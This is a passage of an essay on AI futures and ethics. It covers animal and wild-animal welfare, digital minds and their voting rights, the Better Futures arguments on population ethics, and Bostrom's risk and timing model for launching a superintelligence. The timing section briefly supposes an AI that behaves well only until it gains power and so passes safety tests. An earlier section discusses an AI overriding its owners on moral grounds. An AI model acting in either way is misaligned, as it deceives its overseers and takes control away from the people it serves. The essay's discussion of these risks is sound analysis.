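Most animals are wild, and several participants believed that wild lives contain more suffering than enjoyment. Part of the reason is that some species have many young, and nearly all of them die early. If a fish lays two million eggs over her life and the population stays the same size, only about two of her young will survive to replace her and her mate. Nobody knows how many of the others feel anything before they die. Eckerström Liedholm thinks it only somewhat more likely than not that wild animals' lives are bad overall.

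A superintelligence could be the first thing able to help wild animals. One participant in the symposium imagined people ordering an AI to stop hyenas from eating baby gazelles alive while keeping nature beautiful and ecosystems complex. Another thought good intentions might not help much, because human land use has affected wild animals far more than human kindness has. A civilisation that loved animals but kept enormous numbers of them in bad conditions might cause more suffering than one that disliked animals and left few alive.

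If people settled space, they would multiply whatever they took with them. One participant could imagine humans taking factory farms to other planets. Others thought this unlikely, since nobody would choose to carry a thousand cows on a spaceship to make cheese. They were more worried that people would spread ecosystems, either to produce a good atmosphere or because they like forests.

One participant, Jo, thought that most futures with AGI would be good for animals but that the average would be bad. Jo put the chance that an AI hostile to humans would spread wildlife to other planets at 0.1% or less, and thought a human-friendly AI was at least ten times as likely to do it. Even a small chance can dominate the average. Suppose ending factory farms is worth 1, filling 10,000 planets with wildlife is worth −10,000, and a friendly AI has a 99% chance of doing the first and a 1% chance of doing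 the second. The expected value is 0.99 − 100, or about −99. If wild lives were slightly good instead, the same calculation would favour spreading them everywhere.

#### Fixing today's values in place

Several participants feared that an AI would make today's attitudes permanent. An AI that always obeyed its owners would avoid this, because they could change their minds, but it would also obey owners who didn't care about animals. An AI with its own values might protect animals against its owners' wishes. In *I used to think aligned ASI would be good*, Michael Dickens (2026) doubts that it would be wise to build an AI willing to ban factory farming by itself, because an AI that acts so forcefully on its moral views could cause a catastrophe if those views were slightly wrong.

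It is unclear how current AIs would treat animals' interests. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models lists the "welfare of animals and of all sentient beings" among the values Claude should weigh, but Dickens notes that we can't infer from this what Claude would do when animals' interests conflict with people's wishes.

Training can change how a model treats animals. In *Alignment Midtraining for Animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) trained one copy of Llama 3.1 8B, a small Meta model, on artificial documents that showed concern for animals, and another on documents about urban density. After both copies had learned to follow instructions, the first scored 55.7% on a test of avoiding harm to animals, and the second scored 44.8%. The first also showed more compassion towards humans, with no significant change in safety or ability. This suggests that concern for animals needn't reduce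 concern for people, though we can infer little from a test score about what a superintelligence would do. Eckerström Liedholm would rather work openly with AI companies than fill their training data with artificial documents, because he expects the companies to resent that.

#### Why the estimates differ

| Participant | Chance of going well for animals if it goes well for humans | Main reason |
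|---|---|---|
| Eckerström Liedholm | About 30% | AI will probably adopt something like today's average values |
| Dickens | 70% | A thorough solution to alignment would probably include animals |
| Aidan Kankyoku | 70% | Likely, but not likely enough to stop working on the problem |
| Tristan Katz | 20% | Wild animals matter most, and AI may fix current values in place |
| Buhler | No estimate | Unknown considerations could reverse any answer |

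Dickens shows how he reached his figure. He sees a 30% chance that humanity gets extra time, either because progress stalls or because people decide to wait, and thereby solves alignment thoroughly with something like CEV. Such a solution has an 80% chance of being good for animals. He sees another 15% chance that today's methods turn out to work, and in that case a 50% chance that the result is good for animals. In all the futures with a well-aligned superintelligence, the chance is therefore

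(0.30 × 0.80 + 0.15 × 0.50) / (0.30 + 0.15) = 0.70

If he swapped the 30% and the 15%, the answer would fall to 60%. Eckerström Liedholm's lower figure comes partly from expecting that success would mean an AI with ordinary human values, rather than one that has thought everything through.

The two also differ over what "going well" means. Eckerström Liedholm says things go well for humans if they are at least as well off as now. For animals, he requires that good experiences outweigh bad ones, and by a clearly better ratio than today. A future in which nothing changed would therefore meet his standard for humans but not for animals. If animals only had to be no worse off than in 2026, his estimate would presumably rise.

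Other participants instead set a high bar for what counts as a good outcome for humans. Wall wouldn't say that AGI had gone well for people if it fixed current values in place or gave a few people all the power, which excludes many of the worst futures for animals. Alistair Stewart assumed that a good outcome for humans would include greater moral wisdom, which would lead them to abolish animal exploitation. These definitions alone make the statement almost true.

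Peter Wildeford pointed out a further ambiguity between two questions. The first is whether whatever makes AGI good for humans would also make it good for animals. He was doubtful, because he expects AIs to imitate the human values of about 2025. The second is how animals would fare in a world where humans happened to do well. He was more hopeful about that, though he didn't think it was guaranteed, because a rich and mostly digital society would have little use for factory farms.

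The debate only modestly supports the indirect view. Even Dickens's estimate leaves a 30% chance that animals do badly in a future that is good for people, and it depends on humans getting extra time to solve alignment.

### Minds that benefit more than we do

Digital minds could eventually outnumber humans and animals, and some might have far greater wellbeing than any human can. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2021), Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom call a mind a super-beneficiary if it gains much more wellbeing than a human from the same resources. Such a mind might need few resources to run, think much faster, feel pleasures beyond the human range or have desires that are easy to satisfy.

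These advantages multiply. Suppose the energy one person uses could run 100 digital minds, each of which experiences ten years per calendar year and enjoys each of those years twice as much as the person enjoys a year. Together they would produce 100 × 10 × 2 = 2,000 times as much wellbeing as the person. A superintelligence that maximised total wellbeing would therefore give all resources to the digital minds and let humanity starve.

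Shulman and Bostrom suggest that both sides could get nearly everything they want. If digital minds received 99.99% of all resources and humans kept 0.01%, total wellbeing would be about 99.99% of its maximum. Humans could also do very well, because an economy run by digital minds would be enormous. If it were a million times the size of today's, the human share would be a hundred times everything people now have.

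This bargain is good as long as it holds. Humans would depend on vastly more numerous minds to honor it, and those minds might ask why humans should keep even a small share when they gain so little from each unit of resources. The arrangement also works only for people who want to live well themselves, so it would not satisfy someone who wants most of the universe to stay wild.

The paper also distinguishes super-beneficiaries from super-patients, whose interests would matter more than ours even when both stood to benefit equally. Most people reject the idea that some humans count for more than others, but many think a human counts for more than a mouse. If the reason is our greater mental ability, the same reasoning could imply that a digital mind with still greater ability counts for more than a human.

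Fast copying is a problem for equal votes, as it is for equal shares of the Solar System. If a town had 1,000 humans and one upload, and the upload made 9,999 copies of herself before an election, she and her copies would have 10,000 of the 11,000 votes.

| Voting rule | Votes for the upload and her copies | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| One vote for each mind | 10,000 of 11,000 | Anyone can win an election by copying |
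| Copies share the original's vote | 1 of 1,001 | Each copy has a ten-thousandth of a vote |
| One vote each, but copying needs permission | Depends on how many copies the town allows | Existing voters control who may reproduce |

Human families can also gain votes by having children, but children take years to grow up and often disagree with their parents. The copies can vote the day they are made and will probably agree about everything. That is a reason to treat fast copying differently, though the copies didn't choose how they were created and may have as much at stake as anyone else. Moret's proposal has the same problem, because the AI would have to decide how much weight to give each copy's wishes.

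It is easier to give copies of a digital mind protection from harm than to give them a vote, because protecting one copy from torture doesn't reduce anyone else's protection. A society that couldn't agree on a voting rule could still forbid people to create minds that suffer.

### What developers and researchers think in 2026

All this assumes that some digital minds can feel, and AI companies disagree about whether their models might. Anthropic says it is highly uncertain whether its models have moral status. In August 2025, it gave Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 the ability to end conversations with persistently abusive users, meant for rare, extreme cases.

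Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's work on AI, argues that AIs are not conscious and do not suffer. In his essay *Seemingly Conscious AI Is Coming* (2025), he warns that AIs which merely seem conscious could cause delusions and dependence, and lead people to campaign for AI rights. He wants developers to avoid building such AIs.

Suleyman's warning is serious, but it isn't evidence about whether AIs have feelings, since people could become just as dependent on an AI that did suffer. It is also a better argument against designing AIs to seem conscious than against protecting them from abuse. Anthropic gives up very little by letting a model end a conversation, and the model gains no property or votes. A company that took the possibility of suffering more seriously would have to ask whether it should train and sell models at all.

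Misjudging whether AIs can feel could do great harm in either direction. If people wrongly assume AIs can't feel, companies might mistreat more minds than farms do now. If people wrongly assume they can, humans might hand over wealth and power to machines that gain nothing from either. Asking the models doesn't help much, because they learned to talk about feelings from human writing, and their developers can train them to claim or deny having them.

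Researchers are divided too. Noemi Dreksler and colleagues surveyed 582 AI researchers for *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025). The median researcher gave a 25% chance that an AI with subjective experience would exist by 2034 and a 70% chance by 2100. For *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), Lucius Caviola and Bradford Saad surveyed 67 specialists, many of whom study digital minds or related subjects. Their median estimates that digital minds would exist were 20% by 2030 and 65% by 2100. Many also expected that within ten years of the first digital mind, such minds could together have as much capacity for wellbeing as billions of humans.

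## Could an outcome that most people like still be far from the best?

Suppose an intelligence explosion goes well for people, animals and digital minds. A hundred billion very happy people live on Earth or wherever else they choose. They may do almost anything that doesn't harm others, and they can choose among many communities. Bargaining has replaced war, nature has recovered, and hardly any animal or digital mind suffers. In *No Easy Eutopia*, Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill of Forethought (2025) call this future the common-sense utopia, and argue that even it might achieve only a small part of what was possible.

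They measure how far a future falls short of the best achievable one by comparing it with gambles. Extinction is worth 0, and the best achievable future, which they define as one that is better than 99.99% of the ways things could go, is worth 1. A future is worth 0.3 if having it for certain is exactly as good as a 30% chance of the best achievable future and a 70% chance of extinction. A "mostly great" future is worth more than 0.5, and a eutopia is worth more than 0.9.

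Valuing the common-sense utopia at only 0.1 on this scale is drastic, because it means that a gamble with an 11% chance of the best future and an 89% chance that everybody dies would be better than the utopia for certain. Forethought's *Better Futures*, a collected edition of the essays, adds that such a gamble could be better in this sense and still be wrong to take, because it risks other people's lives.

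### Mistakes that nobody notices

Most people since the invention of farming have lived in societies with slavery, the subjugation of women or brutal punishments, and often even the victims didn't see these as wrong. According to many moral outlooks, a catastrophe is also happening now. An environmentalist might point to the loss of species, an opponent of abortion to more than 70 million abortions a year, and someone who cares equally about all countries to the millions of children who die of preventable diseases. These people can't all be right about everything, but if even one of them is right about the catastrophe they see, the present is far worse than it could be.

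The common-sense utopia could make mistakes that leave its citizens content. It might let humans own digital minds. These minds don't suffer, but owning them may be wrong even if they enjoy their work, and if switching one off counts as death, its citizens may be killing on an enormous scale. The utopia might also discount the future too heavily. At a rate of 2% a year, it would value one good life today as much as about 20,000 good lives in 500 years, and would use up its resources sooner as a result.

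Often no choice is acceptable on every moral view. If a society fills other galaxies with minds that feel bliss but have no knowledge or love, hedonists may be very pleased, but objective-list theorists may be appalled. If it leaves those galaxies empty, some environmentalists will approve, but people who value additional happy lives will think it has wasted nearly all the value it could have created.

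### When one flaw spoils the rest

Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that the value of a future may be a product of several factors, such as happiness, freedom and diversity, rather than their sum. With *n* factors, each scored from 0 to 1, the value is

V = x₁ × x₂ × … × xₙ

Ten good scores can then produce a poor result:

| Scores on ten factors | Average score | Value if the factors multiply |
|---|---|---|
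| All at 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.11 |
| Nine at 1, one at 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.10 |
| All at 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.54 |
| All at 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.90 |

In the paper's example, a future's value is the product of five factors, each with a random, independent score between 0 and 1. The average future is worth about 0.03, and even a future better than 99.9% of the others is worth only 0.48.

Multiplying the scores makes good sense for some factors but less for others. If the minds that fill the future can't feel anything, it hardly matters to a hedonist how many there are, but a world with half as much art isn't obviously half as good. The scores may also not be independent, since a society wise enough to treat digital minds well would probably be more sensible about other things too. If all five random scores were always equal, about one future in eight would be mostly great, compared with fewer than one in a thousand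 if they were independent.

The model also leaves out futures that are worse than nothing, because multiplying scores between 0 and 1 can't give a negative number. Allowing negative scores doesn't fix this. Nine scores of 0.9 and one of −0.5 give −0.19, which seems reasonable, but a second terrible flaw at −0.5 would make the value positive again, so the calculation has to count bad things separately. This matters in practice because making a civilisation larger or more powerful is a mistake if it mainly spreads suffering. In the *Better Futures Discussion Thread* of April 2026, on the Effective Altruism Forum, Moorhouse agreed that the essays don't discuss negative futures. He said he and MacAskill wanted a more focused argument and didn't consider such futures very unlikely or unimportant.

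### Making people happy or making happy people

The philosopher Jan Narveson wrote in 1973 that we are in favour of making people happy but neutral about making happy people. Someone who agrees will find little wrong with the common-sense utopia's population of a hundred billion. But if every additional happy life makes the world better, that is a tiny fraction of the number of people the galaxies could support. *Population Ethics*, an online article, surveys five main approaches to whether adding happy lives makes the world better.

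Two hypothetical worlds show how much the choice matters. A life at zero is again neither good nor bad, and both worlds include everyone alive at the start.

| View | Quiet world: 100 billion people at 90 | Full world: 100 trillion people at 10 | Better world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total: add up all wellbeing | 9 trillion | 1,000 trillion | Full |
| Critical level of 20: add up how far each life is above or below 20 | 7 trillion | −1,000 trillion | Quiet |
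| Average wellbeing | 90 | 10 | Quiet |
| Neutral about new people: look only at those alive at the start | 90 each | 10 each | Quiet |

On the total view, the quiet world is worth less than 1% of the full one, though nobody living there would notice anything missing. On the critical-level view, however, the full world is worse than having no people.

Each view has an implication that is hard to accept. The total view implies that enough lives barely worth living would be better than any number of wonderful ones, which the philosopher Derek Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion. The neutral view holds that having a child makes the world neither better nor worse. If a couple could have no child, a child with a wellbeing of 50, or the same child with a wellbeing of 90, this view implies that both worlds with the child are exactly as good as the world without, and therefore as good as each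 other, even though the child is better off at 90.

A defender of neutrality can reply that the worlds with and without the child are impossible to compare, rather than equally good. Moorhouse and MacAskill mostly set aside views on which some outcomes can't be compared, which Forethought calls a very substantive assumption. Their case for a narrow target is therefore much weaker against people who care about making people happy and accept this version of neutrality.

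Other philosophers doubt that good things can make up for suffering. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Minimalist Axiologies* (2024) explores views on which less of a bad thing is always better and nothing has positive value of its own. On these views, an empty world would be perfect, and the common-sense utopia would come close because it contains so little suffering. Settling billions of galaxies would mostly create more opportunities for suffering.

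### Does value keep growing?

On a linear view, twice the resources, used equally well, produce twice the value. About 20 billion galaxies are within reach, so a perfect society that stayed in the Milky Way would achieve about one 20-billionth of the possible value. A society would also need to use the galaxies well. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect the best uses of resources to be far better than ordinary ones, just as the best experiences seem to be far better than ordinary experiences. In one survey they cite, more than half of respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense. If an ordinary use of a galaxy produced 1% as much value as the best use, a civilisation that settled every galaxy but used them all in ordinary ways would achieve only 1% of the possible value.

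On linear views, only an extremely narrow range of futures comes close to the best. But these views also imply that a 0.001% chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, is better than a guaranteed common-sense utopia. Few people accept this, and many would take it as a reason to reject the linear view rather than the utopia.

A bounded view sets a ceiling on value, so extra resources matter less as a civilisation approaches it. For this to apply to humanity's resources, the ceiling has to be on the difference that humanity makes, not on the value of the whole universe. Space probably contains so many other civilisations that humanity would add only a tiny amount to the universe's total, and over such a small range, value rises almost in proportion to resources.

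The treatment of bad things then becomes decisive. Let one unit of good be a common-sense utopia around one star, and let one unit of bad be an equally large hell. A simple curve with a ceiling of 1 is f(x) = x / (x + 1), which gives the single utopia a value of 0.5. There are two ways to combine G units of good with B units of bad:

- separately, V = f(G) − f(B);
- jointly, V = f(G − B).

A civilisation with a billion stars, one of which is a hell, has a value of almost 1 if its goods and bads are counted jointly, but only about 0.5 if they are counted separately. With nine hells, the separate method gives a value of 0.1. Under that method, a future must therefore contain practically nothing bad to score well.

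The joint method is much easier to satisfy, but it has an odd result. A million galaxies of bliss and a million galaxies of torment cancel out to a value of 0, yet adding one happy star raises the value to 0.5. Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that only a small and rather implausible group of views makes a mostly great future easy to reach. But the right view could still be in that group, and every view they consider has some consequence that is hard to accept.

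Someone who can't choose between the views might average them. In one example, the common-sense utopia is worth 0.0001 on a linear view and 0.8 on each of two bounded views. With equal confidence in all three, the average is 0.53. This average assumes that the difference in value between extinction and the best future is equally large on every view. If the difference is much larger on the linear view, that view should get more weight.

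The choice of method can reverse a decision. A safe plan might have a 90% chance of the common-sense utopia, a 5% chance of eutopia and a 5% chance of extinction. A bold plan might have a 70% chance of eutopia, a 20% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of dystopia. Simple averaging strongly favours the safe plan, while a method that gives more weight to the linear view favours the bold one. The essay draws no firm conclusion.

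MacAskill has since proposed a different way to limit value. If value adds up, the best future might consist of one kind of happy mind, copied as many times as physics allows. Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026), a draft based on his work with Christian Tarsney, proposes that each additional near-duplicate experience adds less value. For example, if the value of each kind of experience is x / (x + 10), where x is the total wellbeing of that kind, then a hundred units of wellbeing in identical experiences are worth 0.91, but a hundred units spread evenly across ten very different kinds are worth 5.

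This favours a varied society over endless copies, though a hundred billion people might still cover only a small part of the range of possible experiences. The default version of the view treats suffering the same way. The LessWrong post *The Saturation View some responses* objects that factory farming would then count as less bad than people often assume, because so many of the animals suffer in similar ways. MacAskill admits that the view's implications for very bad worlds are hard to accept, but he thinks any view that rejects extreme gambles will have similar problems.

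### Would societies come to aim at the best?

People can hit a narrow target if they aim at it. Very few arrangements of metal can fly, but aeroplanes are common because engineers set out to build them. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), also by MacAskill and Moorhouse, examines whether most people with power would come to understand what makes a future good and want to bring it about. Working out what people would want if they reflected is not enough, because a society must also choose to reflect and then act on its conclusions.

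Most people already agree that health, wealth and freedom are good. But these help with almost any goal, so the agreement may end once everyone has plenty of them. Some agreement also comes from pressure. After years of pressure from the US government, the Mormon Church gave up polygamy in 1890, when its president reported a divine revelation.

Moral progress offers some hope, but many past reforms happened because the people being wronged could protest and strike. Chickens can't do this, and designers could make digital minds that never complain. Wealth won't necessarily make people generous either. The essay estimates that the world's billionaires could earn about $800 billion a year from their $16 trillion, and that they give away about $50 billion a year, or 6% of those potential earnings. Someone who owned a galaxy might use the resources they didn't need to make more copies of themselves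 instead of giving them away.

Superintelligent advisers could correct many errors, but people might ignore them. If you suspected that after a million years of reflection you could no longer justify buying your partner a birthday present when strangers needed the money more, you would probably still buy it. The essay presents this as a dilemma. If there are moral truths that don't depend on us, they may seem so alien that people who learn them aren't moved to act. If there are none, people have little reason to end up with exactly the same values. The first claim may be too pessimistic, since moral arguments have led abolitionists and vegetarians to change their lives. The second is harder to answer if very few outcomes are close to the best, because even small remaining differences in values would then be enough to miss them.

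### What trade could rescue

A minority that cares about the best future could still bring about much of it by bargaining. If most people want the common-sense utopia and a few want as much happiness as possible throughout the universe, the majority could keep the Milky Way and the minority could take every other galaxy. Both would get nearly everything they wanted. People with different ideals can also share the same resources. For example, those who value bliss and those who value wisdom could build a society of blissful, wise people.

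Two groups with linear views gain less from trade. If each begins with half the resources, even a perfect compromise can at most double what each gets. Groups with similar goals may also have less to offer each other. Two religions that both want to fill the galaxies with worship, but of different gods, may find no compromise, whereas either could bargain with environmentalists.

Larger gains are possible when many people share a weak preference, as when people could all give up simulating themselves in exchange for something everyone likes. But each of them would still prefer that only the others give this up. Forethought tentatively suggests spreading power widely while letting governments tax people to fund shared goods that voters choose. These taxes would also force some people to pay for things they don't value, and a dictator would not need to bargain with anyone.

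Threats could undo much of this. If Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, Alice can threaten to mistreat millions of them unless Bob hands over his galaxies. Bob is worse off whether he gives up his galaxies or refuses and she carries out the threat. Suppose carrying out threats uses 2% of all resources, the other 98% go to good purposes, and each unit of bad counts 30 times as much as a unit of good. The future is then worth 0.98 − (30 × 0.02) = 0.38, so it is no longer mostly great.

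Unlike fanatics who want to hurt people for its own sake, Alice gains from cruelty only if it frightens Bob into giving in, so a law against threats, or a reliable refusal to give in, might deter her. But Forethought isn't sure that everyone would agree to such a law or that it would last. If threats use up a small but meaningful share of resources, Forethought expects a mostly great future only on bounded views that count good and bad jointly and don't weigh bad things very heavily. If people could prevent threats, the future would look much more hopeful on the other bounded views too, but would remain doubtful on the linear ones.

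MacAskill now puts the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, at 5% to 10% of what it could be, up from his earlier estimate of below 1%. This is a judgement, but it affects what he thinks people should work on. Forethought's *Introducing Better Futures* separates the chance of surviving from the quality of the future if we do. With an 80% chance of survival and a quality of 10%, the expected value is 8%. Removing every risk to survival would raise it to 10%, while doubling the quality would raise it to 16%. The comparison doesn't show which would be easier to achieve.

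### People who are content with less

The citizens of the common-sense utopia might find all this baffling. *Viatopia and Buy-In* observes that most people are satisficers, who are content once life is good enough. Someone who keeps promises, raises kind children and enjoys the garden doesn't seem to have failed anybody because a distant galaxy is empty. People who never exist can't complain. A supporter of the total view can answer that a world may be worse even if nobody has a complaint, but that doesn't show that someone living such a life has a duty to fill the galaxy.

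Moorhouse accepts part of this objection. In the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, he warns that a future worth 0.00001 sounds barren, even though its joy and freedom would be real and could far exceed everything people have enjoyed so far. He also describes a coherent outlook on which a great future is much easier to reach. Someone with this outlook wants their own part of the universe to go well and the rest to contain nothing repugnant, but doesn't mind what else happens there.

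This is a good defence of a utopia whose only fault is being small, but it doesn't justify mistakes that harm others. If the citizens own digital minds that have a claim to be free, the citizens' contentment doesn't show that the outcome is good.

Another participant in the thread preferred to think of society as a ship drifting through better and worse waters. The participant would rather improve the ship, since it will probably never reach the perfect island. MacAskill's more recent proposal is similar.

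### A target for people who don't know the answer

Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), by MacAskill, defines viatopia as a society that hasn't reached a near-best future, and may not know what one would look like, but is in a good position to get there. The idea is that a civilisation can improve its prospects before it knows what to aim for, just as teenagers who don't know what they want to do can still benefit from a good education. One version is the "long reflection", an earlier idea of MacAskill and the philosopher Toby Ord, in which humanity makes itself safe and then takes its time to work out what a flourishing society would be.

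MacAskill contrasts viatopia with two other approaches. Utopians choose a final destination, but past utopias often look dreadful to later generations. Others prefer to solve the most urgent problems one at a time, which the philosopher Karl Popper called piecemeal engineering. But during an intelligence explosion, many urgent problems would arrive together, and people would need a way to decide between curing diseases sooner and slowing down to become wiser.

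His provisional list of ingredients starts with things that help a society whatever its goals are, including wealth, scientific knowledge, the ability to avoid war, gains from trade and a very low risk of catastrophe. He adds conditions that help it choose well. People should keep many futures possible and reflect on their values, better arguments should win over time, and these arrangements should be hard to overturn.

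Some of these ingredients conflict. Rules that protect a good constitution from being overturned would also protect a bad one. The list also leaves questions of timing open. In the April thread, one participant wanted to pause AI development at once, partly to study how AIs could reason better about ethics. Another thought a pause might be ten times as useful for that research once AI was capable enough to help.

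Cosmos Institute's *Optimization and its Discontents* draws on Popper to argue against ranking possible futures at all, because nobody can know now what people will later discover or value. This objection is stronger against calculating the value of the common-sense utopia than against viatopia, which assumes that we don't know. But even viatopia requires some idea of which changes would put society on track. Charbel Raphael, who likes viatopia, notes that shared values usually emerge from history rather than design, though the UN Charter shows that countries can sometimes agree on a direction. Raphael would combine viatopia with local experiments and a budget for urgent problems.

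Keeping options open also harms some people more than others. A temporary ban on settling distant galaxies would do little harm to anyone alive today, but a ban on irreversible changes to human minds would do much more harm to an 80-year-old whose only chance of avoiding death was to become an upload.

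## How can an outcome be tested before it happens?

Everyone, including an 80-year-old who hopes that a superintelligence will save her life, has to decide whether to support an intelligence explosion before seeing how it turns out, because a failure might be permanent. Beforehand, people can calculate who would probably gain, inspect a prediction of the result, and check their own judgement for bias.

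### Risky surgery

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) calculated whether launching a superintelligence would benefit people who are already alive. He compares the launch to a dangerous heart operation, rather than to Russian roulette as some writers do. The operation could kill the patient at once, but without it the patient will die of the disease. The disease stands for the deaths that already happen, about 170,000 every day.

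His simplest model offers a choice between launching now and never launching. If *x* is the chance that the superintelligence kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when

(1 − x) × life expectancy afterwards > life expectancy without it

Bostrom puts remaining life expectancy without superintelligence at 40 years, because a newborn can expect to live to about 73 and the median person is a little over 30. For people who survive the launch of superintelligence, he assumes that medicine keeps their risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. Their life expectancy would then be roughly 1,400 years (1 ÷ 0.0007). If x is the risk from launching, launching raises life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, which means when the risk is below about 97%.

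The figure of 40 is rough, but replacing it with 50 only lowers the limit to 96%. The figure of 1,400 matters much more. It may be too low, since a superintelligence might also prevent accidents, but it depends on ageing being curable and everybody getting the cure. If remaining life expectancy rose only to 60 years, the limit would be 33%.

### Better years, later years and extra years

Life after a successful launch might also be better. Health economists use surveys to give years of life a weight for quality, and Bostrom adds such weights to the model. If *q* is the quality of a year and *m* the yearly risk of death, with 0 marking life before the launch and 1 life after it, the condition is

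x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁) / (q₁ × m₀)

Bostrom makes two further changes that favour caution. First, he gives extra years of life diminishing value. Ten extra years seem to matter more to someone who would otherwise die at 30 than to someone who would otherwise die at 1,390, and few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining life and dying now. On the curve he takes from health economics, 1,400 years are worth about 14 times as much as 40 years, rather than 35 times. Second, he applies a yearly discount to the future.

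Applied to the choice between now and never, his formulas give these limits:

| Assumptions | Highest risk at which launching beats never launching |
|---|---|
| 1,400 years | 97% |
| 1,400 years, each twice as good | 99% |
| 60 years, each twice as good | 67% |
| 1,400 years, with diminishing returns | 93% |
| 1,400 years, discounted at 3% a year | 44% |
| 1,400 years, discounted, twice as good, with diminishing returns | 61% |

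Discounting reduces the value of the long life most, because at 3% a year a 1,400-year life is worth less than twice as much as a 40-year one. The 97% figure therefore depends on people valuing a year of life in 3000 as much as next year.

### How long to wait

"Now or never" is also a false choice, because people could wait while researchers make the AI safer. Waiting has a cost, since some people die before the launch. In Bostrom's basic timing model, which has no discounting or quality weights, the best moment to launch is when the risk has fallen to

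(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

where *r* is the rate at which safety work reduces the risk. If the risk starts at 50%, the results are:

| Yearly reduction in the risk | Best wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | 50% |
| 5% | 8.8 years | 32% |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 19% |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3% |
| 90% | 1.7 years | 1% |

Very slow progress makes waiting pointless, and very fast progress soon finishes the job. The longest waits come in between.

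Bostrom expects safety work to go fastest just after the AI is built and before anyone releases it, because researchers can then study the real system. He therefore suggests building the AI quickly and then pausing for months or a few years, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He warns that a badly designed pause could push the work into secret military projects or become a permanent ban.

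A pause leaves time for tests. In one version of the model, the AI's initial risk is equally likely to be 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%. Researchers run a test each time their work has cut the risk by another fifth, and an AI with a 30% risk has a 30% chance of failing. By the first test, the average risk is 40%. A pass lowers the estimate to about 24%, and a fail raises it to about 64%. The best plan is then a rule for responding to results rather than a fixed date. However, an AI that behaved well only because it was waiting for power would pass more often than the model assumes, so a pass would be weaker evidence of safety.

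### Whose date?

The best date for the average person isn't the best for everyone. In the basic model, if the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, someone with ten years left to live should want to wait about four months, and someone with 60 years left should want to wait nearly 13 years. People who are poor or in pain also have less to lose and more to gain.

Many moral views give extra weight to benefits for people who are badly off. Bostrom argues that this favours an earlier launch, because the old and the sick may not live to see a later one. The conclusion depends on who counts as badly off. If about 70 years is a full share of life, the old have already had theirs and an early launch mainly endangers the young, so the best date would be much later.

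Bostrom rejects the idea that people eventually have had enough life. He thinks extra years seem unattractive at 80 because they usually bring illness and loneliness, which a superintelligence could cure. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month out of a year of life in exchange for excellent health. The study is good evidence that old people value their lives, but weaker evidence that they would risk their grandchildren's lives to live longer.

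### Killing 97% to save 3%

In a footnote, Bostrom lets *x* stand for either the chance that everybody dies or the expected share of humanity that dies. One critic applied the second reading to an unpleasant case in which someone could give 3% of people 1,400 more years by killing the other 97%. The average would be 0.03 × 1,400 = 42 years, which is more than 40, so the deal passes the test.

Nearly everyone would call this deal an atrocity, but the critic argued that the original gamble is worse for anyone who cares even slightly about future generations. Under the deal, the surviving 3% could have children and rebuild, whereas the gamble has a 97% chance of leaving nobody alive.

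Bostrom replied that the simple model shows only that a launch would raise life expectancy at risks of up to 97%. He had never meant it to show that a 97% risk is acceptable, and it leaves out how the gains and losses are spread. He added that killing people by lottery may be morally different from letting technology advance, even if the numbers are the same, and that the lottery produces extremely unequal results.

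These replies are reasonable, but even if they are right, a plan can pass the calculation and still be monstrous. The more careful models have the same weakness. If safety work cuts a 50% risk by 5% a year, the best time to launch under the basic timing model is when the risk reaches 32%. Expected deaths are then the same as for a launch certain to kill 32% of people.

### What the calculation leaves out

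Most people care about more than the length and quality of their own lives. Bostrom considers this briefly and expects it to make little difference, because grandparents who want a later date for their grandchildren's sake balance out grandchildren who want an earlier one for their grandparents' sake. His argument covers only people who are already alive.

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Haggstrom objects that most people wouldn't accept even a 1% chance of an AI apocalypse in 2030 in exchange for a thousand-year life. He thinks nobody should launch a superintelligence without the consent of a solid majority of the world's population, and is shocked that Bostrom never mentions consent. He also accuses Bostrom of arguing boldly for speed while officially recommending no policy, which gives Bostrom a disclaimer to fall back on.

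Bostrom has answered similar criticism by saying that he wouldn't endorse this view as the whole of morality. He sees it as one part of a more complicated view, or one party in a moral parliament, and thinks it is useful to work out what each part implies. He also doubts that people care as much about distant generations as his critics suppose, because governments spend far more on their present citizens than on preventing climate change or storing nuclear waste safely.

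He may be right about governments, but even modest concern for the future changes the result a great deal. In the example where a 50% risk falls by 5% a year, people willing to give up a tenth of their life expectancy for later generations could wait about 22 years instead of nine. The risk at launch would then be 16% instead of 32%.

The model also treats death as the worst possible outcome. If a failed launch instead led to lasting servitude bad enough to cancel out 1,400 good years, the highest acceptable risk in the simplest version would fall from 97% to 49%. If the servitude cancelled out 14,000 good years, the limit would be 9%.

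The formula doesn't include animals or digital minds. Bostrom mentions the suffering of animals in his introduction, but he puts digital minds among the "arcane" matters that he leaves for later work. Two launches that both cured ageing would therefore score the same even if one doubled the number of factory farms and the other closed them.

Bostrom gives slower routes to a long life some attention, but not enough. He shows that if medicine were about to cut the rate of ageing by 90% without superintelligence, it could be worth waiting perhaps 50 years for a much safer AI, but he doesn't estimate how likely such a breakthrough is. If there were a 20% chance that ordinary research would bring everyone the same 1,400 years, life expectancy without superintelligence would be 0.8 × 40 + 0.2 × 1,400 = 312 years, and the limit on acceptable risk in the simplest model would fall to 78%. When readers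 raised this, Bostrom agreed that progress in longevity medicine would justify a longer wait, but said that it had been slow and that treatments might be too expensive to reach most people.

The calculation is therefore a good reply to the assumption that waiting does no harm. But it compares an intelligence explosion only with a future without one, and it can't show whether the AI would do as well as altruistic people.

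### One person who can say stop

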